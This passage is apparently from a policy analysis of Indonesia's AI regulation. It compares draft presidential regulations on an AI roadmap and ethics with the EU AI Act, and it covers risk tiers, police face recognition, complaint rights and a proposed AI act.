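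These faults are reasons for Indonesia to copy the Act selectively. The EU has limited powers over its members' national security, which helps explain the military exclusion, but Indonesia has no such constraint. Rules for the police also matter more in Indonesia, where the police spent heavily on AI between 2021 and 2024. The Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match from remote face recognition before anyone acts on it, though national law can exempt the police. Without that exemption, such a rule might have helped the two people Indonesian police misidentified in 2022.

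### Could Indonesia enforce it?

A law like the EU's needs authorities that can read technical documents, test systems and challenge companies' assessments. Nugraha and Shinta warn that developing countries often lack the expertise to oversee AI and may come to rely on foreign consultants. Even the EU postponed the high-risk duties, largely because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

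Indonesia's capacity to enforce AI rules varies by sector. The ministry was able to suspend access to Grok in January 2026 because blocking a service is fairly simple. Finding out whether a bank's model discriminates is harder because it requires access to data and people who can analyse them. But Indonesia already has a financial regulator that supervises banks, and the EU Act gives financial supervisors responsibility for banks' use of AI. Credit scoring would therefore be one of the easier places to start.

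Police systems would be much harder to regulate, because the communications ministry is poorly placed to discipline another powerful part of the state. Pamungkas and colleagues ask for AI policy to be independent of the state's security agenda, but formal independence would not be enough without an authority that can inspect police systems and order officers to stop using them.

The coalition's presumption of liability would shift some enforcement to the courts. The bank would have to show that it was not at fault, so a rejected borrower would not have to prove how an opaque model had failed. This could make up for a weak regulator in some cases, but only for people who suspect that AI harmed them and can afford to sue. The food stall owner may not know that the bank used AI, so the law would first have to require the bank to tell her.

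## The draft regulations and proposed AI bill measured against his demands

The ministerial regulation that ELSAM hoped to influence in 2024 apparently never appeared. In 2025 the communications ministry turned to presidential regulations, which rank higher and can bind every ministry. By then Djafar had publicly called for binding rules and for rules that set out categories of risk. The drafts can also be judged on whether they give people enforceable rights, though this test is partly inferred from his 2025 criticism that another bill neglected the protection of individuals. He listed no such rights in 2024.

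### From one regulation to two

In July 2025 Nezar described a planned presidential regulation as the first legal umbrella for AI, according to VOI's *Government Prepares AI Presidential Decree, What Will Be Regulated?*. By September the ministry was completing two drafts. Edwin Hidayat Abdullah, its director general of digital ecosystems, said in VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations* (2025) that one draft, a national AI roadmap, was meant to foster innovation and the other dealt with ethics.

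The ministry consulted more widely than BPPT had in 2020, when no human rights organisation sat in the ethics and policy group. As Pamungkas and colleagues describe it, the 2025 task force had seven working groups, and civil society organisations joined four of them, including those on ethics and policy. But the ministry kept missing its dates:

| Target | Promised document | What happened |
|---|---|---|
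| End of 2024 | Ministerial regulation on AI | The ministry turned to presidential regulations |
| Mid-2025 | Roadmap | The ministry moved the date to October |
| October 2025 | Roadmap | The ministry moved the date to early 2026 |
| Early 2026 | Roadmap regulation | Officials were still preparing it in June |

*AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move* (Juwita, 2025) reported that the ministry had completed the roadmap draft in August 2025 and sent it to the State Secretariat, and that the Law Ministry was reviewing it. On 27 July 2026, the ministry announced that the government had finished drafting the rules on the roadmap and ethics, according to *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced completion of drafting* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). That notice refers to a single presidential regulation, so the government may have merged the two drafts.

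Although drafting was complete, no signing of the rules appears to have been reported by early December 2026. In August officials still described the rules as forthcoming, and in mid-November a senior member of parliament said that Indonesia had no specific AI regulation.

The roadmap draft is mainly a plan for building an AI industry. Fitrianggraeni and Putri, of the law firm Anggraeni and Partners, describe a "Sovereign AI Fund" for investment and fast-track projects such as food price prediction and tuberculosis screening. A task force under the communications minister would coordinate the work and monitor progress. A presidential regulation cannot replace the EIT Law or the PDP Law, so the firm goes too far in calling this one a single legal basis that would replace scattered rules. The minister, Meutya Hafid, also expected ministries and agencies to write their own AI guidelines once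 the roadmap was out.

### What the ethics draft contains

The draft on ethics is more relevant to Djafar's demands. Two law firms, one of them writing on Mondaq, have summarised a version dated 27 January 2026. The government may have changed the text before it finished drafting in July.

The draft keeps the nine values of the 2023 circular and adds three levels of risk:

| Level | What it covers | Examples |
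|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | AI that threatens users' safety and human rights | Live face recognition that monitors people in public places without a legal basis; social scoring that decides access to services |
| High | AI that uses sensitive personal data, or may significantly affect rights, safety or areas such as health, jobs, finance and law enforcement | Support for medical diagnosis; credit assessment |
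| Low | AI that poses little or no threat to human rights or safety | Government information chatbots; product recommendations on shopping sites |

Makarim & Taira S. write that the draft prohibits AI in the unacceptable category. The summary on Mondaq defines the category without mentioning a ban. The difference matters because the label "unacceptable" has little effect unless someone has a duty to stop.

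The duties fall on companies and institutions that supply data, develop AI, provide systems or operate them. All must adopt safeguards covering eight subjects, including transparency, fairness, security and human control. High-risk systems face stricter rules and supervision, including the data protection impact assessment that the PDP Law already requires. Ministries, agencies and businesses would have up to two years to prepare. Even if the president had signed the regulation in December 2026, they could have taken until the end of 2028.

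The main check on a business is its own assessment of matters such as bias, privacy and accountability for decisions. Ministries would report regularly on their sectors and receive complaints. The communications ministry would run a shared monitoring system, whose technical details the draft does not specify, and could set up a National AI Ethics Forum.

Makarim & Taira S. says that the draft sets no express sanctions, yet its diagram of the complaints process ends in sanctions if nobody corrects the problem. These would most likely come from other laws, since the firm names the EIT Law, the PDP Law and the Copyright Law as sources of legal risk.

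### Live face recognition at a demonstration

Suppose the police film a demonstration in central Jakarta, and software compares every passing face with a list of wanted people. The software wrongly matches a student, and officers detain her.

Under the January draft, the system's risk level would depend largely on how the words "without a legal basis" are read. The police could point to their general statutory powers to keep public order. Neither law firm reports a rule on how specific the legal basis must be. Article 28J of the constitution requires an act for any limit on people's rights, so an internal police regulation would not be enough, but general police powers are set out in an act. If those powers were enough, the system would be high risk instead of unacceptable, because it uses biometric data for law enforcement. The police would then need safeguards and would assess the system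 themselves.

Article 10 of the draft exempts "strategic and sensitive" matters of national defence and security from monitoring and evaluation, and the police could argue that a large demonstration qualifies. The ethical principles would still apply, but nobody would have to check whether officers followed them.

The EU AI Act is far more specific. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned the police from using live face recognition to identify people in public places, except where it is strictly necessary to:

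- find particular victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, or missing people
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- locate or identify suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, national law must allow the use. The police must assess its effects on fundamental rights and get approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and must stop and delete the data if approval is refused. They also may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

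A European police force therefore could not scan the whole demonstration for anyone it wanted. It could search for a suspect in a listed crime. The software might still identify the wrong student, but officers would need more than the match to detain her.

The EU ban also has gaps, because it covers only live identification for law enforcement. Searches of recorded footage fall under the high-risk rules, which do not yet apply. In the Ade Armando case of 2022, the Indonesian police seem to have identified suspects from images after the assault, so a ban on live face recognition would probably not have helped the two people they misidentified.

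### Is the draft binding?

Unlike the 2023 circular, the ethics draft would be binding. The president can use a regulation to give ministries duties and deadlines and to require them to supervise their sectors. He also commands the national police, so a presidential regulation could be a good way to restrict police use of AI. This makes the exemption for security matters a more serious weakness.

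Its power over companies is weaker. Juwita reported that the roadmap regulation would contain no penalties because only acts can impose legal sanctions. This is right about criminal penalties, but an agency could still use sanctions from an existing act, perhaps under Article 40A of the EIT Law. Parliament could go much further in an act by creating new offences, setting fines for breaking AI rules, giving people a new right to compensation, and setting up a regulator with its own powers of investigation.

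Some people close to the drafting thought the lack of new penalties was sensible. Hammam Riza, who chairs KORIKA, the association that promotes AI innovation, told VOI in September 2025 that "we should not be in a hurry to talk about hard law". He did not want the rules to burden innovation and preferred to make full use of existing rules.

This argument has some merit. Small developers could struggle to comply with vague ethical values if violating any of them carried a fine, and some harms from AI, such as fraud, are already illegal. But someone has to enforce the existing laws. Heru Sutadi, director of the Indonesian ICT Institute, warned in October 2025 that the PDP Law's missing implementing rules could delay AI oversight, and he called for a dedicated AI law. In May 2026 the data protection authority still did not exist, according to a member of parliament quoted in Perpustakaan DPR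 RI's *RUU tentang Keamanan dan Ketahanan Siber* (2026).

The draft formally meets Djafar's demand for binding rules. It would create legal duties, but a company that ignored them would face consequences only if another law imposed any.

### Is it graded by risk?

The draft comes closer to his demands on risk. It has the risk categories he called for in May 2024, and two of its examples of unacceptable AI resemble uses that the EU bans or restricts. In August 2026, *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems* (Kurniawan, 2026) reported that officials said the final rules would require human oversight and set duties for higher-risk AI according to its level of risk.

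The grading is crude, however. Any system that uses sensitive personal data counts as high-risk, and the draft's list of such data includes personal finances. An app that sorts a user's own spending into groceries and rent could therefore be classed with a bank's credit model, although a mistake by the app does little damage. A company could also classify a harmful system as low-risk, because businesses assess their own systems and the draft, as summarised, does not require outside approval of the classification.

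Pamungkas and colleagues had also recommended self-assessment, but as a voluntary step until companies had a legal duty to look for and prevent human rights harms, and for systems below the high-risk level. The January draft relies on it for high-risk systems as well.

### Does it give people enforceable rights?

The draft is weakest on rights, though it improves on the circular, which had no complaints route. Under the draft, someone could report an incident to a ministry or agency, which would pass the complaint to the business. In Makarim & Taira S.'s diagram, the two sides then go through mediation, the business improves its system or settles the individual case, and the complainant learns the result. Neither firm describes a right to compensation or to have a decision reversed.

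It is also unclear who could complain. The ministry has been preparing more detailed rules to carry out the ethics regulation, and Ramzy M., of the digital rights group SAFEnet, quotes some of the draft clauses in a 2026 position paper. The clauses let "users" report incidents, and define a user as someone who uses an AI system directly. On this wording, many of the people with most reason to complain would have no right to do so, including the student at the demonstration, who never used the police software, and loan applicants scored by a system that only the bank's staff can see.

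Ramzy's paper would open the system to anyone whom AI affects directly or indirectly, including groups and communities. It also proposes deadlines and duties for whoever runs the AI system:

- acknowledge a complaint within 24 hours and resolve it within 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 days
- have a person with the power to overturn a significant decision review it on request, and reply in writing within 14 days
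- keep records of the system's inputs and outputs for at least five years
- report serious incidents to the ministry within three days, without waiting for a complaint
- correct the decision and restore the affected person's position within 90 days of a proven incident

The proposed record-keeping would help the student show what the software had done. People could sue if an operator mishandled their complaint, and would not have to use the complaints system first. This right would rest on the EIT Law, which already allows claims against operators of electronic systems that cause losses. This is prudent, because implementing rules could not create an entirely new kind of lawsuit.

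Alia Yofira, now of PurpleCode Collective, contributed to the paper. She appears to be the former ELSAM researcher who asked in 2020 for a right not to be subject to automated decisions. Six years later, the paper's demands include something close to that right. The paper also cites a media monitoring project that has recorded 123 incidents affecting 162 people in Indonesia since 2022. These figures probably understate the problem, since many people never learn that AI was involved in a decision about them.

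### Djafar's objection to binding ethics

Djafar does not appear to have commented publicly on either AI draft. The closest he came was an article on the Law Ministry's cybersecurity and cyber resilience bill. In *The militarization of Indonesia's cybersecurity framework*, Djafar and Al Araf (2025) argued that the bill put national interests first and did not mention protecting individuals, although citizens are the main victims of cyberattacks. They also objected to giving the armed forces a role in enforcement.

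Other civil society groups shared the concern about the military. *Pentingnya Pendekatan Berbasis Hak Asasi Manusia dalam Legislasi Keamanan Siber* (Nabiyyin, Pamungkas and Jannah, 2025) called for removing from the bill the armed forces' power to investigate non-military crimes. Junico Siahaan, a member of parliament's Commission I, responded to such criticism in May 2026 by saying that the bill was about defending networks against attack and would not stop people from expressing opinions. His response addressed the fear of censorship but not the objection to military investigators.

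The cybersecurity bill would become an act, with the legal force that the AI drafts lack, but Djafar still found it a threat to democracy and the rule of law, so binding force alone was not enough for him. A binding AI act that let the security services use face recognition freely could be worse for the student than a weak ethics regulation.

The article's passage on AI complicates his earlier demand. The cybersecurity bill included provisions on AI and a code of ethics. Djafar and Al Araf accepted that legislation should provide standards for AI, but wrote that "ethics belongs to the realm of soft law" and that the state should not put ethical principles into binding regulation. The January draft does almost exactly that by moving the circular's nine values into a presidential regulation.

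This need not contradict what he said in 2024. He may have wanted binding duties, with ethics as voluntary guidance alongside them. If so, he would probably object to the regulation's basic design but might accept its risk levels and complaints process. The argument has limits, because many legal duties, including the duty not to discriminate, began as ethical principles. It works better against vague values, because a court can decide whether a bank tested its credit model for bias but would struggle to decide whether the bank had paid enough attention to "inclusivity".

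By May 2026 Djafar was executive director of another organisation, Catalyst Policy Works. Discussing the cybersecurity bill again, he said rivalry between agencies was a major obstacle. The cybersecurity agency, the communications ministry, the intelligence agency and the police each had their own laws and felt secure in their own powers, he said. AI policy would have the same problem if every ministry wrote its own guidelines, as Meutya expected them to.

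### The proposed AI act

In *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*, Putra (2026) reported on 17 November that Commission I had asked for an AI bill to be included in the 2027 national legislative programme, parliament's list of bills for the year. Dave Laksono, the commission's deputy chair, said Indonesia urgently needed specific AI rules and was falling behind countries including Malaysia and Singapore. Singapore is an awkward example to cite in support of an act because its 2024 guidance on generative AI was voluntary.

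Support for an act had been growing outside parliament. In September, The Jakarta Post's editorial board wrote in *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) that relying only on executive orders and decrees was "fundamentally insufficient" for such a consequential technology.

The commission's request was flexible. Dave said the medium-term list would do if the bill could not go on the short-term one, and the commission left the parliamentary legislation body to judge how urgent the bill was. Bob Hasan, who chairs that body, said the bill could join the short-term list if it had an academic paper, a study that sets out the reasons for a bill and its legal basis. Without one, he thought it belonged on the medium-term list.

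Putra's report describes no provisions, so the AI bill cannot yet be judged on how it handles risk or rights. Commission I was also still working on the cybersecurity bill, which parliament had first introduced in July 2019.
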